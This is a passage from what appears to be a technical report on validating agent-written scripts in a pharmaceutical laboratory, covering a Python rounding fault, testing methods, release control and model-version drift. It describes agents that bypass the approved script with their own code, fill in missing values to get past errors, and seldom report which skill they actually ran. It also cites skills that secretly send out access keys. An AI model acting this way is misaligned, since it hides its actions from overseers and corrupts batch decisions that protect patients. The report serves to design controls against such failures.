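Nobody has yet tested the Envelope as a whole. Mandl and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and have no general method for choosing the relevant properties. The Envelope's parts are mostly familiar from ordinary software development. The most useful one for a laboratory is probably the requirement that the company fix the conditions before the agent starts work. For a frozen procedure, the exit check runs once for each version. Mandl and colleagues treat the Compiled AI pipeline as this limiting case, in which all variation ends before routine use.

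*PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a small system in which an external program accepts or rejects the code. The program checks, in order, the syntax, undefined names, the agreed interface, the imports, whether the code runs, and how it behaves. A second model may veto code that passes these checks, but it cannot approve code that fails them. This would also be a sensible role for a model reviewer in a laboratory. In Iscan's experiment, the system passed the checks in 8 of 9 attempts, against 0 of 9 for a model that only revised its own code. This result shows that the system helps a model pass the checks, but it does not measure how many wrong programs the checks would accept.

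### The rounding fault

Under the pharmacopeia's rounding rule, which most people learn at school, the laboratory looks at the first digit after the last place in the limit and rounds up if that digit is 5 or more. A tablet at 84.5% therefore rounds to 85% and meets a limit of 85%. Python's `round()` rounds halves to the nearest even number, which keeps long sums from drifting upwards because halves go up about as often as they go down. Code that used it here would round 84.5 to 84 and wrongly fail the tablet.

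The fault makes the script too strict at some lower limits and, as in the earlier impurity example, too lenient at some upper ones. A result 0.5 below a lower limit is wrongly rounded down when the limit is odd, because Python's function rounds halves to the even neighbour. The table shows the effect of this rounding at two values of Q and at an upper limit on water content, where the function rounds 2.5 to 2.

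| Test | Correct verdict | Verdict with `round()` |
|---|---|---|
| Q = 80%, six units: one at 84.5%, the rest at 90% | Pass | Test more units |
| Q = 80%, twelve units: one at 64.5%, the rest at 90% | Pass | Test more units |
| Q = 80%, 24 units: one at 54.5%, the rest at 90% | Pass | Fail |
| Q = 75%, six units: one at 79.5%, the rest at 90% | Pass | Pass |
| Q = 75%, twelve units, all at 74.5% | Pass | Test more units |
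| Water content, at most 2%: result of 2.5% | Fail | Pass |

In the third row, the script fails a good batch outright. In the fourth row, the same script gives the right answer because the limit, 80%, is an even number. A laboratory that tested the single-tablet limits only with a product at Q = 75% would miss the fault.

A boundary test uses values at a limit and just on either side of it. The European Commission names boundary testing, along with calculations and error handling, among the areas companies should test most. Here a single boundary test, the first row of the table, exposes the fault, but the tester has to choose the right boundary. The limit in the specification is "at least 85%", but because of the rounding rule, verdicts change at 84.5. A tester who goes by the stated limit and tries 84, 85 and 86 will see three correct verdicts. The useful values are 84.4, 84.5 and 84.6.

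Replacing `round()` with a home-made function that rounds halves up does not fully solve the problem, because computers normally store decimal fractions in binary, and many of them have no exact binary form. Python stores 2.675 as a number slightly below 2.675, so the script rounds it to 2.67, even though the rule calls for 2.68. Python's decimal module avoids this if the script reads the numbers as text and tells the module to round halves up. The shared rounding module should work this way, and its tests should include values with two and three decimals.

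### What a series of passed tests proves

Boundary tests find the faults that somebody thought of. Random tests can find others, and they let the tester estimate how often the script goes wrong.

The earlier calculation for agent runs also applies to random tests of a script. If the script passes all *n* of them, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the fraction of inputs for which its verdict is wrong, is:

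*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Random tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The rounding fault could easily go undetected in 299 random tests. This example assumes a product with Q = 80%, normally distributed tablet results with a mean of 93% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and an instrument that records one decimal. In roughly one batch in 2,000, one of the first six tablets will then come out at exactly 84.5%. The chance that 299 random tests include such a batch is 1 − 0.9995²⁹⁹, or about 14%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 5,990 tests.

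So a laboratory could run 299 tests, see no failure, and correctly state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though the script still has the fault. If the script judged two thousand such batches a year, it would give about one wrong verdict annually.

The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The tester draws the inputs independently, from the same mix that the script will meet in use. If real inputs drift away from that mix, the bound no longer applies.
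- The expected verdicts are right. Nobody will work out 2,995 of them by hand, so the laboratory needs a second program to do it, and the two programs may share an error.
- The script stays the same throughout. If it fails a test and the agent repairs it, the count starts again with new tests, because the agent has now fitted the script to the old ones.
- The agent has not seen the tests. Otherwise it could write a script that passes all 299 and fails elsewhere.

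The first assumption matters a lot. If the tester checks the rounding function alone and draws values evenly between 0.0 and 150.0, Python's function gives a wrong result for 75 of the 1,501 possible values, or one in twenty. Fifty-nine random tests would then have a 95% chance of finding the fault. The same fault has a failure rate about a hundred times higher here because the inputs come from a different mix.

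The bound also treats all wrong verdicts alike, although a bad batch that passes may harm patients and an unnecessary second stage only adds some hours of work. A laboratory that wants to assess how often bad batches pass should draw extra random cases from batches that ought to fail and report a separate bound for them.

### Static analysis, property-based tests and proof

For the dissolution script, static analysis is most useful for enforcing the laboratory's own rules. A short program can reject any script that calls `round()` outside the shared module, which removes this fault from the whole library even if no one has written a test for it. A similar rule could forbid network calls and writing to the result folder, both of which the requirement prohibits.

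General-purpose checks of this kind provide little evidence about whether the verdicts are right. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write input scripts for a program that simulates the motion of atoms. A parser checked whether each script followed the rules of the language, and the share that passed rose from 74% to 91% over about a year of model releases. Experts then judged the scripts that ran, using a checklist with a target value and a tolerance for each physical quantity. On the hardest of three tasks, only one of 80 scripts was fully correct as first written.

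These models date from August 2024 to April 2026, and the simulation language is far less common than Python, so a laboratory should expect better results from a current model. The useful finding is the gap between scripts that parse and scripts that are correct. The checklist is also a good pattern for laboratory software, because the experts compared stated quantities with stated limits and did not need to know the language in depth. An analyst could check the dissolution script's table of Q values in the same way.

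Holbrook and colleagues also packaged the automatic checks as a tool that a model could use while it wrote. With this tool, two models produced five fully correct scripts out of six, a promising result from a very small sample. The tool applied fixed rules that the models had not written. Giving an agent such feedback during development makes sense, as long as the final acceptance tests stay separate.

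In a property-based test, the tester writes down a general rule that should hold for all inputs instead of an expected answer for each one. A tool, such as the Hypothesis library for Python, then generates many inputs, searches for one that breaks the rule, and simplifies it so that a person can see what went wrong. The dissolution script offers several such rules:

- If one tablet's result goes up and everything else stays the same, the verdict must not get worse.
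- If a batch has to go to S3, swapping a tablet from the first twelve with one from the newest twelve must not change the verdict, provided that the batch would still have had to go to S3.
- If Q and every result go up by exactly one point, the verdict must stay the same.

The second rule would expose a script that counts low units only among the newest twelve. The third would expose the rounding fault, even if the tester did not know about it. At Q = 80%, Python's function rounds 84.5 to 84, so the tablet misses the limit of 85. When Q and the result are both one point higher, the function rounds 85.5 to 86, so the tablet meets the limit of 86. The first rule would not find the fault, since Python's function never gives a smaller number for a larger input. The third rule exposes the fault only if the tool generates a value such as 84.5, so the tester should have it generate many results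 close to the limits.

These tests need no expected verdicts, so it is practical to run thousands of them. They also partly protect against shared errors, because the tester states what must be true of the verdicts without repeating the calculation. But a script that always returned "fail" would satisfy all three rules, so the laboratory still needs ordinary tests.

A proof covers every permitted input. For a small function, the laboratory can get the same certainty by trying them all. The rounding function accepts values from 0.0 to 150.0 with one decimal place, so it has only 1,501 possible inputs, and a computer can check its outputs against a list of correct results in less than a second. The laboratory cannot test the whole script this way, because six tablets alone allow about 10¹⁹ combinations.

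Formal verification replaces the trials with reasoning. Somebody writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows. At S1, for instance, the proof only has to cover the lowest of the six results, since the other five can't change the verdict if that one meets the limit. Even an untrustworthy model can write the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid argument from any author. Few tasks better fit Mandl and colleagues' recommendation to give agents work that is much easier to check than to produce.

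Python's interpreter reliably follows the code, unlike the language models that carried out the compiled banking rules. But a proof about exact numbers does not cover a script that uses binary fractions, and it normally leaves out how the script reads the file and looks up Q. It also does not reveal mistakes in the specification. If the specification wrongly says to round before averaging, the checker will confirm that the script does so for every possible batch.

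A formal proof probably isn't worth the effort for a single hundred-line script. An exhaustive test of the rounding function, a few dozen boundary tests and a careful reading establish nearly as much, and an inspector can follow them. A proof is easier to justify for the modules that every script in the library shares, since one error there affects all the scripts.

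## Releasing the procedure and controlling how agents call it

After the dissolution script has passed its tests, the laboratory must make sure that exactly this file is used to evaluate every later batch. Ordinary configuration control does this as well for agent-written code as for any other code. The calling agent is harder to control because it can still choose another procedure, supply the wrong data or misreport the result.

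### From a tested file to a released version

A release could take seven steps, each of which prevents a particular failure.

1. The laboratory computes a hash of the script, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes. The test report and the approval both quote it. If somebody tidies up the file after the last test, the hashes no longer match.
2. It locks the dependencies by listing the exact version and hash of every module that the script loads, including the shared rounding module. A later edit to that module then can't change verdicts unnoticed. Locking also prevents mix-ups between files with the same name. Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Agent Skills*, describe a public library in which 40 skills each contain a file called `_common.py`. A single Python process that loaded two of these skills would use whichever file it imported first.
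3. It packs the script, its modules and the Python interpreter into a fixed image, a complete copy of the software environment, and repeats the acceptance tests there. Otherwise the script could pass on one computer and round differently on another.
4. The technical reviewer and the quality unit sign for that hash, so nobody can use their approval for a different version. Under the European Commission's draft of Annex 11, a signed record must either be impossible to change or show up as unsigned after a change. For signatures on paper, the draft suggests printing the hash on the signature page.
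5. The laboratory puts the image in a store that agents can read but not write to. An agent that runs into an error then can't "repair" the approved script. The draft likewise limits all users to the access their job requires.
6. It names an owner and enters the script in a list of released procedures. Without an owner, a script may stay in use long after the product's specification has changed. The current Annex 11 requires an inventory of systems, and ISPE objected that the new draft leaves it out, because a company then has no easy way to confirm that it has validated them all.
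7. The runner, the program that starts the script, checks the hash before each run and writes an entry in the audit trail. If a defect turns up later, the laboratory can find every verdict that the faulty version produced.

The entry should contain the time, the script version and hash, the image, the input file and its hash, the product code, the value of Q and its source, the verdict, and the account and model version that made the call. The draft requires an audit trail for "manual user interactions", and an agent's call is not obviously manual, so the laboratory should write its own requirement to log agent calls. It should also give the agent its own account, because if the agent uses an analyst's login, the audit trail will attribute its calls to the analyst.

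### Three failures with a correct script

Suppose the laboratory releases a first version of the script that takes a file name and a value of Q from the agent. The script returns the verdict to the agent, which enters it in the batch record. The table combines the audit trail with the batch-record verdicts for three batches of products with Q = 80%.

| Run | Batch | Units | Q | Stage | Script's verdict | Batch record |
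|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | A | 1–6 | 75% | S1 | Pass | Pass |
| 1042 | B | 1–6 | 80% | S1 | Test more units | – |
| 1057 | B | 7–12 | 80% | S1 | Pass | Pass |
| No entry | C | – | – | – | – | Pass |

For batch A, the agent took Q from an outdated specification, so six tablets at 82% passed at S1. The entry looks normal, so somebody has to compare its Q with the product table to see the error.

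Batch B had one tablet at 62% among its first six, and the next six were all above 85%. The agent supplied only the second six results, so the script applied S1 and passed the batch. If the agent had supplied all twelve, as it should have, the script would have applied S2, found a tablet below 65% and required twelve more tablets. This error is easy to search for, since no batch should have two S1 entries for the same test.

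For batch C, the agent wrote its own short program instead of calling the script. Its verdict may well be right, but no validation evidence covers it. The laboratory can't detect this failure from the audit trail alone, because the trail has no entry for batch C. It has to compare the trail with the record of verdicts and look for any verdict that has no matching run of the script.

Storing approved code does not ensure that agents run it. Iscan's system only adds stored skills to the model's prompt, and the model writes a complete new file each time. This is reasonable because the system checks every new file, but rewriting a procedure for each use would defeat the purpose of validating it once.

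### Guards on inputs and results

The second version of the script should take one argument from the agent, the number of a dissolution test in the instrument's database. This input is typed, meaning the script accepts only an existing test number, so the agent can't supply a list of results or a value of Q. The script uses the test number to fetch the product code and the results of all units, and looks up Q in the master table.

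A rule that every result must lie between 0 and 150% catches many unit errors, but a similar rule for Q would not have caught the error in batch A, because 75% is a normal value. Only the master table shows that it is wrong for this product. Under the European Commission's draft, critical data that people enter by hand should have plausibility checks, and validated interfaces should replace manual transcription where possible. An agent copying a number between systems can make the same mistake as a person, so the same preference for validated interfaces should apply.

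To prevent the error with batch B, the script can require the unit numbers to start at 1 and have no gaps. This check fails if an analyst restarts the numbering for the second six units, so the script should also search the audit trail for an earlier S1 run on the same batch. If the laboratory has to repeat a test, for instance after an equipment fault, a person can authorise the second run and record the reason.

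The script should also reject anything outside the range the laboratory validated. For example, it returns no verdict for an extended-release product, because that isn't in the controlled list. Liu and colleagues propose typed rejections, in which the software returns a fixed code for the reason. They also propose checking at execution that the permissions and data versions are still valid. Their small test program gave the specified answer for all 1,024 combinations of artificial faults.

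A refusal can itself cause trouble, since agents usually try to get past errors. An agent with write access might respond to an error about a missing value for unit 7 by filling one in. The refusal should therefore go to an analyst, and the agent should have no write access to the results. The guards need to be tested, like the rest of the script.

Only the runner should have permission to write the verdict into the batch record. The agent can still explain the verdict to an analyst, but it can't change "test more units" to "fail" in the record or enter a verdict from its own code. This restriction handles batch C more reliably than any instruction to use the approved script.

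### How often agents choose the wrong procedure

Most of the evidence on selection concerns Agent Skills, the folders of instructions and scripts described earlier. An agent normally sees only a skill's name and a short description until it opens the skill. An agent would face much the same choice with a catalogue of frozen procedures.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, tested what happens when two installed skills do the same job. They ran 312 pairs with three models in the coding agent Claude Code. The agents used the intended skill in about 70% of runs when only that skill was present, and in about 50% when a similar one was also present. They completed as many tasks in both cases, but with the similar skill present they sometimes missed requirements that only the intended skill contained. For example, one skill for saving progress notes forbade any change to the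 project's version history, but an agent with a similar skill also installed committed the work anyway.

In the 113 runs where the other skill replaced the intended one, the agents named the skill they had used in only 0.9% of their final replies. A laboratory therefore can't rely on the agent's own account of what it ran.

In Claude Code, a skill in a user's personal folder overrides a project skill with the same name. An analyst's forgotten draft could therefore run in place of the approved version, so the laboratory should keep personal folders out of the production environment.

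Agents more often overlook a skill than pick the wrong one. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 97% of runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 32%. With as many as 29 unrelated skills added, most failures were runs in which the model opened no skill. In the dissolution laboratory, such a run would look like batch C. The models that followed skills best also tended to be worse at avoiding skills that did not apply, which is another reason to have the script reject unsuitable inputs.

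Agents find it harder to select the right skill from a larger library, but the size at which selection becomes unreliable varies. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a test in which selection stayed accurate with 16 to 64 skills, got worse at around 128 and dropped sharply at 256. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) explains that such tests should measure selection separately from task success, because a task that tolerates errors can succeed even after a wrong choice. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash got worse at selecting skills after about 26 extra ones were added, while another model still selected well with more than 190. Newer models will probably do better, but a laboratory can't assume that its own agent does, and updating the agent's model may change the result.

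For the dissolution test, the laboratory can avoid the problem with fixed routing, because all forty tests a week need the same script. The instrument's software can start the runner as soon as a test is complete, so no agent has to choose a script. A weaker form of routing lets the agent choose but corrects its mistakes. Yan and colleagues added a small program that blocked the agent's first attempt to open the wrong skill and pointed it to the right one. The agents switched in 96% of 179 cases. That is a large improvement for such a simple measure, but a fixed call is better for batch decisions because it doesn't depend on the agent switching.

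An agent should choose which procedure to call only where requests vary, for example when analysts ask free-form questions about old results. The answers to those questions aren't used to release a batch.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

When an agent does choose a procedure, it relies on the description, and many descriptions are poor. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) checked a sample of 10,000 skill files and found at least one defect in 89% to 95% of them, depending on how strict the thresholds were. Problems with the description were among the three most common types of defect. Many of the defects are formal, such as a description that is too short, so the figure is weak evidence of how often anything goes wrong.

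Contradictions are more serious. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, found at least one contradiction in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub. For instance, the documentation of a charting skill requires the data to be sorted before plotting, but its example code doesn't sort them. The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one such contradiction. The three models failed by following it in 30%, 24% and 12% of runs, and the best of them often detected the problem and worked around it. The risk from a contradiction therefore depends on which model calls the skill, and a laboratory that controls both the skill and the model should remove the contradiction.

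Some code also does things that its description leaves out. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) identified 413 skills with undisclosed behaviour that affects security. In 212 of them, the undisclosed behaviour was reading passwords or access keys and sending them to an outside service. Another 1,106 had descriptions that were merely too coarse.

For the dissolution script, the laboratory can copy the description from the approved statement of intended use and include it in the hashed package. "Judges immediate-release tablets in the controlled list against the three-stage table; not for extended-release products" is specific enough for the agent to recognize when not to call the script. "Judges dissolution results" would be too broad. The tester can then give the agent about twenty requests, half of which should not lead to a call, and check whether it calls the script only when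 it should. This test is too small to prove that the agent is reliable, but it will expose a badly worded description.

### Approved separately, harmful together

Two procedures can each work as validated and still give a wrong result when run in sequence. Suppose the laboratory buys an instrument that records two decimals, but the script accepts only one. The agent first runs an approved formatting procedure, which correctly rounds a tablet's result from 84.46% to 84.5%. The script then correctly rounds 84.5% to 85%, and the tablet meets the S1 limit. Rounding 84.46% directly to a whole number gives 84%, which misses the limit, so the laboratory should have tested six more tablets.

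The largest study of skill combinations, *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), concerns security. The researchers examined 1,520 public skills and kept the 651 that passed a check individually. They then automatically scanned all 211,575 pairs for dangerous combinations of abilities, such as one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the network. The scan flagged 22% of the pairs. From a human audit of a sample of 200 flags, they estimated that about 18% of all flags were real risks.

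A real risk in this sense means only that harm is possible. When the researchers asked models directly to download and run a program, one complied almost every time and another refused. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, so the skills did not cause it. The study gives a good reason to examine installed procedures together, but it does not estimate how often a combination causes harm.

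Checking every pair soon becomes impractical. Forty procedures make 780 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, and sequences of three add many more. Liu and colleagues argue that a company should authorise the whole path a request takes, including its data and permissions, and not just each component. The laboratory can do this by having every procedure list the sources it accepts data from. The dissolution script would accept results only from the instrument's database and would reject the formatting procedure's output. Reviewers then have to assess only the listed connections, and most laboratory scripts will have one or two.

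### How a public library versions and tests its skills

These controls have spread outside regulated industry, for example to the library that Kassis and colleagues describe and maintain. In late August 2026, its release v2.65.0 contained 163 skills for scientific work. Every release has a tag that points to an exact state of the files, and users can fix their installation to one tag. Each skill also has its own version number. The maintainers publish almost ten releases a month and ask researchers to cite both the tag and the skill's version, because a citation without the tag doesn't identify what ran.

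The testing is less complete. Automatic checks cover the headers of all 163 skills. The 105 skills that contain scripts each have a set of tests, but only 20 of these sets run automatically when somebody proposes a relevant change, mostly because the others need special software. Under the contributor guide, maintainers should run the other 85 before a release, but the repository has no record of whether they did. Kassis and colleagues state that none of the checks establishes whether a documented procedure is scientifically correct.

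A drug maker could adopt the version scheme almost unchanged. The tests would not be enough, because an inspector will treat a test without a recorded result as if nobody ran it. A company could still start from a skill in the library, as it would from an agent's draft, and validate its own copy.

Nobody has measured how often agents select the right skill from this library. Kassis and colleagues compared the wording of the skills' descriptions and found that most have little in common, apart from some close pairs such as two chemistry toolkits. They recommend installing only the skills a project needs. One skill in the library helps laboratories validate analytical methods, and its description mentions dissolution. An agent with this skill installed might open it when an analyst asks about a dissolution result, although the skill is not meant for judging batches.

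### Does an unfrozen caller make validation pointless?

One could object that validating the script addresses the smaller source of error. If the agent supplies a wrong value of Q or a wrong file in 1% of calls, the laboratory gets about twenty bad calls in two thousand each year, however well it has tested the script. Lowering the script's own error rate from one in a thousand to zero would prevent only about two errors a year.

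The arithmetic is right for the first version of the script, which accepted whatever the agent supplied without checking it. But if the guards stop nineteen of the twenty bad calls, one remains, and the script's own errors are no longer a minor part of the total. The guards are also code inside the script or the runner, so the laboratory can rely on them only because it has validated them.

Validation also makes the remaining errors easier to find. A reviewer who suspects a verdict from a validated script only has to check whether the right data went in, whereas an untested script would also require working out the verdict again. A program can check the data for every run by comparing the audit trail with the master table. Laboratories have always accepted the same division with human analysts, and they qualify balances even though an analyst can still weigh the wrong sample.

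The objection does hold where there is no record to check the agent's choice against. If the agent reads twelve results from a photographed notebook page and types them in, the script will correctly judge numbers that may be wrong, so its validation doesn't establish anything about the batch. The laboratory then needs either a person to compare the numbers with the page or a direct connection to the instrument.

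## Deciding what to re-validate after a change

A new language model can change how a validated procedure behaves, depending on what the model does for the procedure. A quality manager may well worry about this, because vendors release new models every few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to the release tracker endoflife.date.

### What a model update can affect

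If the model only wrote the dissolution script, updating the model does not change the script. The script keeps the same hash, and the test report still applies to that exact file. This remains true when the vendor retires the model.

If the script contains a bounded model call, the laboratory has to test that step again because such calls inherit the model's variance, as Trooskens and colleagues note. The draft of Annex 22 would keep a language model's labels out of batch decisions, so the laboratory might use "relevant" and "not relevant" only to choose remarks for a monthly summary. If it then changed the model that assigns those labels, it would have to test the labelling again, but not the acceptance table.

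If the updated model is the calling agent, the script still evaluates its inputs as before, but the agent may select a different procedure or supply different arguments, so the laboratory has to re-test both. The re-test is short for the second version of the script, which accepts only a test number. If the instrument's software starts the script, no agent makes the call and there is nothing to re-test.

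If an agent rewrites the code, the laboratory has a new version that the old evidence doesn't cover. This applies even to a one-line repair, though its review can be short.

A laboratory may use one model to write, label and call procedures. Replacing that model is then several changes, and the laboratory has to assess each of them. The list of released procedures should therefore record which model does what in each procedure, so that the laboratory can look up the procedures that an update affects.

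### How much answers change between versions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how individual answers change when a customer upgrades to a newer model. They sent each of 900 public test items on specialist knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions 50 times to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test found that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the version labels, the same method found no such changes.

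Across three model upgrades, each tested on three sets of items, all nine comparisons showed better results on some items and worse results on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the items. In the six comparisons where the average improved, results got worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. A company that looked only at the average would have accepted the upgrade in all six cases.

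Changes in format were a separate problem. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scoring program tolerated small differences in format. A person reading the answers would hardly have noticed these differences, but a script that expects the exact label "not relevant" might reject the label if a full stop follows it.

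These rates are probably higher than they would be for a simple labelling task. Xu and Wu chose sets with many items that at least one model got right only some of the time, because items that models always get right or always get wrong can't show what an upgrade changes. The models also come from a single vendor. The finding that gains and losses occur together probably holds more widely than the percentages do.

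A laboratory that runs each test only once will miss many of these losses. Xu and Wu drew one answer per model at random and compared them. Only 87 of the 202 cases in which an item had reliably got worse showed a change from right to wrong. The comparison also showed 88 such changes on items that had not reliably got worse. If the new model labels a remark correctly 80% of the time, the remark has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of passing all 14 of 14 runs.

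The laboratory has to run the whole set after a model update because it has no reliable way to predict which items will get worse and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared candidate warning signs, such as changes in the probability a model gives to an answer, and found none that works across updates.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple statistic for comparing the results. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) be the outcome that version *t* gives for input *x*. The drift between two versions is

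*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

the share of inputs whose outcome differs. If 6 of 200 test remarks get a different label, *D* is 3%, and an analyst reads those six. A difference may be an improvement, so the number alone doesn't decide anything. The statistic also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. It works well for two labels, but it would miss a summary that had become wrong.

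The laboratory should also run the old version twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes early work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which a single version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again. A 3% difference between the old and new versions would mean little if the old version already varied that much between runs.

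### Hosted models that change or disappear

A company may not know when a model on a vendor's servers has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5, repeated after two months under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Customers had reason to expect changes, because the vendor can point that name at a newer version.

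A name that stands for one fixed version gives better, but perhaps not complete, protection. Anthropic promises in its documentation that the weights and configuration behind an existing model identifier stay the same. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour shifted under such an identifier. One measured component of its bias halved while a related one did not change, so a single overall score could have hidden the shift. The study points to the vendor's serving software, which customers can't control, and recommends recording the date of each test along with the model's name.

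*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked the protocol and the model's name and inferred an unannounced update. They may be right, but a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros in every run, and this is only one case.

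The problem is not new. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. It also cites Anthropic's report on three bugs in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. In the paper's own small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The trial used the web interface, which doesn't show exact model versions, so it could not establish the cause.

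Vendors also withdraw models, and software that calls a withdrawn model stops working. According to the website Private DevOps, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would remove six dated model versions on 11 December. One of them, the GPT-5 version of August 2025, will have lasted about sixteen months. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date. Sixty days is short for a company that has to write a test plan, run it and collect signatures, so the labelled test set should exist before the notice arrives.

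In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether switching from a dated version to the general model name would be safe when the dated version is shut down. Switching to the general name may prevent an interruption, but the company would no longer know which version it is using. For a bounded call in regulated work, it is better to re-test with the named successor and then switch to it. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids both silent updates and forced retirement, but it must control the servers and serving software itself.

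None of this touches the plain dissolution script, which would keep running if every vendor shut down tomorrow.

### What the draft annexes say about change

The European Commission's draft of Annex 11 would require companies to control any change to configuration, hardware, software, platform or operating system under defined procedures. They would have to re-qualify and validate the system when a significant change may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. They would also have to update the requirements as the system changes and base new tests on them, since a tester could otherwise check the new version against a description of the old one.

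Clause 10.1 of the draft Annex 22 is stricter about skipping a re-test. PIC/S would have companies put the tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before use. Companies would document and evaluate any change to these, including changes to the physical objects the model receives as input, such as a new colour of tablet shown to a camera. They would have to fully justify any decision not to re-test.

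Only the Annex 11 text would apply to the plain script, but the laboratory would benefit from adopting the rule on justification too, because in two years staff may not remember why a test seemed unnecessary. For an update of the author model, a sufficient justification would be "The new model version did not write, edit or run any part of this release."

The procedure should be lighter for some changes than for others, and *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, an article for GMP practitioners, recommends grading it this way. The article says that a deadline of one year after the application is unacceptable for a hot-fix (an urgent repair), and that this deficiency keeps occurring.

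### Changes with no model in them

Most changes that can break the dissolution script have nothing to do with AI. A new version of Python may handle numbers differently, as the earlier rounding example showed. The laboratory can postpone this by keeping the old version in its fixed image, but not forever. The Commission's draft would require companies to validate applications on an updated platform before the vendor's support for the old one ends, and to isolate unsupported platforms from networks. Complete isolation would stop the script from working because it needs to reach the instrument's database.

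The script's guards should catch an instrument update that changes a column name, a unit or the number of decimals. They would miss an update that made the instrument export results already corrected for the volume removed with each sample. If the script then applied the same correction again, every value would be slightly wrong but still look normal.

Specifications change too. If the company raises a product's Q from 75% to 80%, the code stays the same, but someone has to check the new entry in the controlled table. The entry also needs an effective date, because a batch tested under the old specification should get the same verdict if someone reruns the script on it.

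A new site or product changes the intended use, even if no file changes. Consultant Sachin Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes an AI tool that proposed risk levels for manufacturing deviations. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Deviations at the packaging site contained none of the words the tool had been trained to recognize, and it rated them all medium or low, although some should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before any new site can use the tool.

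The dissolution script can't misread vocabulary, but a second site may number its tablets differently or record a repeated test under the original test's number. Before anyone relies on the script there, the laboratory should run it on old files from that site whose verdicts are known.

### Finding everything that a change affects

A laboratory with forty procedures needs a way to find the ones that a change affects. In dependency-based invalidation, the laboratory records what each item relies on. After a change, it treats the evidence for everything that depends on the changed item as out of date until someone has checked it. Liu and colleagues include this method in their architecture to make the spread of a change explicit.

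The records form a graph. An arrow runs from *u* to *v* if *v* relies on *u*. If *C* is the set of changed items, the laboratory has to re-check

*R*(*C*) = all items that it can reach from *C* by following the arrows.

Suppose the shared rounding module changes, and 25 of the forty scripts load it. The graph's arrows lead from the module to those 25 scripts, and from there to any procedure that uses their output. All of these need re-validation, while the evidence for the remaining procedures still holds. An update of the author model doesn't require re-validating the script, because the script produces its verdicts without the model and so no arrow connects the model to them.

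Sometimes the laboratory can stop early. If a programmer rewrites the rounding module to make it faster, a computer can compare the old and new versions on all 1,501 one-decimal values from 0.0 to 150.0. If the results all match, a script that rounds only those values will behave as before, and a short run in the new image is enough. A script that also rounds values with three decimals needs more testing, because the comparison didn't include them.

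The method fails when a dependency is missing from the records. Suppose the script reads numbers correctly only because the computer's regional setting uses a decimal point, and nobody wrote that down. When a technician changes the setting, nobody re-tests the script because the graph has no arrow from the setting to the script. Liu and colleagues list shared state and undeclared effects among the ways supposedly separate parts of a system can influence each other.

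The laboratory can find many of these gaps by running the script in an isolated environment, logging every file, setting and service it uses, and comparing the log with the declared list. This check is important for agent-written code because the agent may have explored the whole computer while writing and picked up a path or setting that nobody mentioned to it. But a log won't show that the script relies on analysts entering the first six tablets before the next six, so someone has to ask the analysts about the order they use.

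The opposite mistake is to record dependencies so broadly that any change requires re-validating every script. If all forty scripts list "the server" as a dependency, each security patch invalidates the whole library. It helps to record more specific dependencies, such as the particular database driver a script loads, and to have tests that are quick to repeat.

### Regression suites

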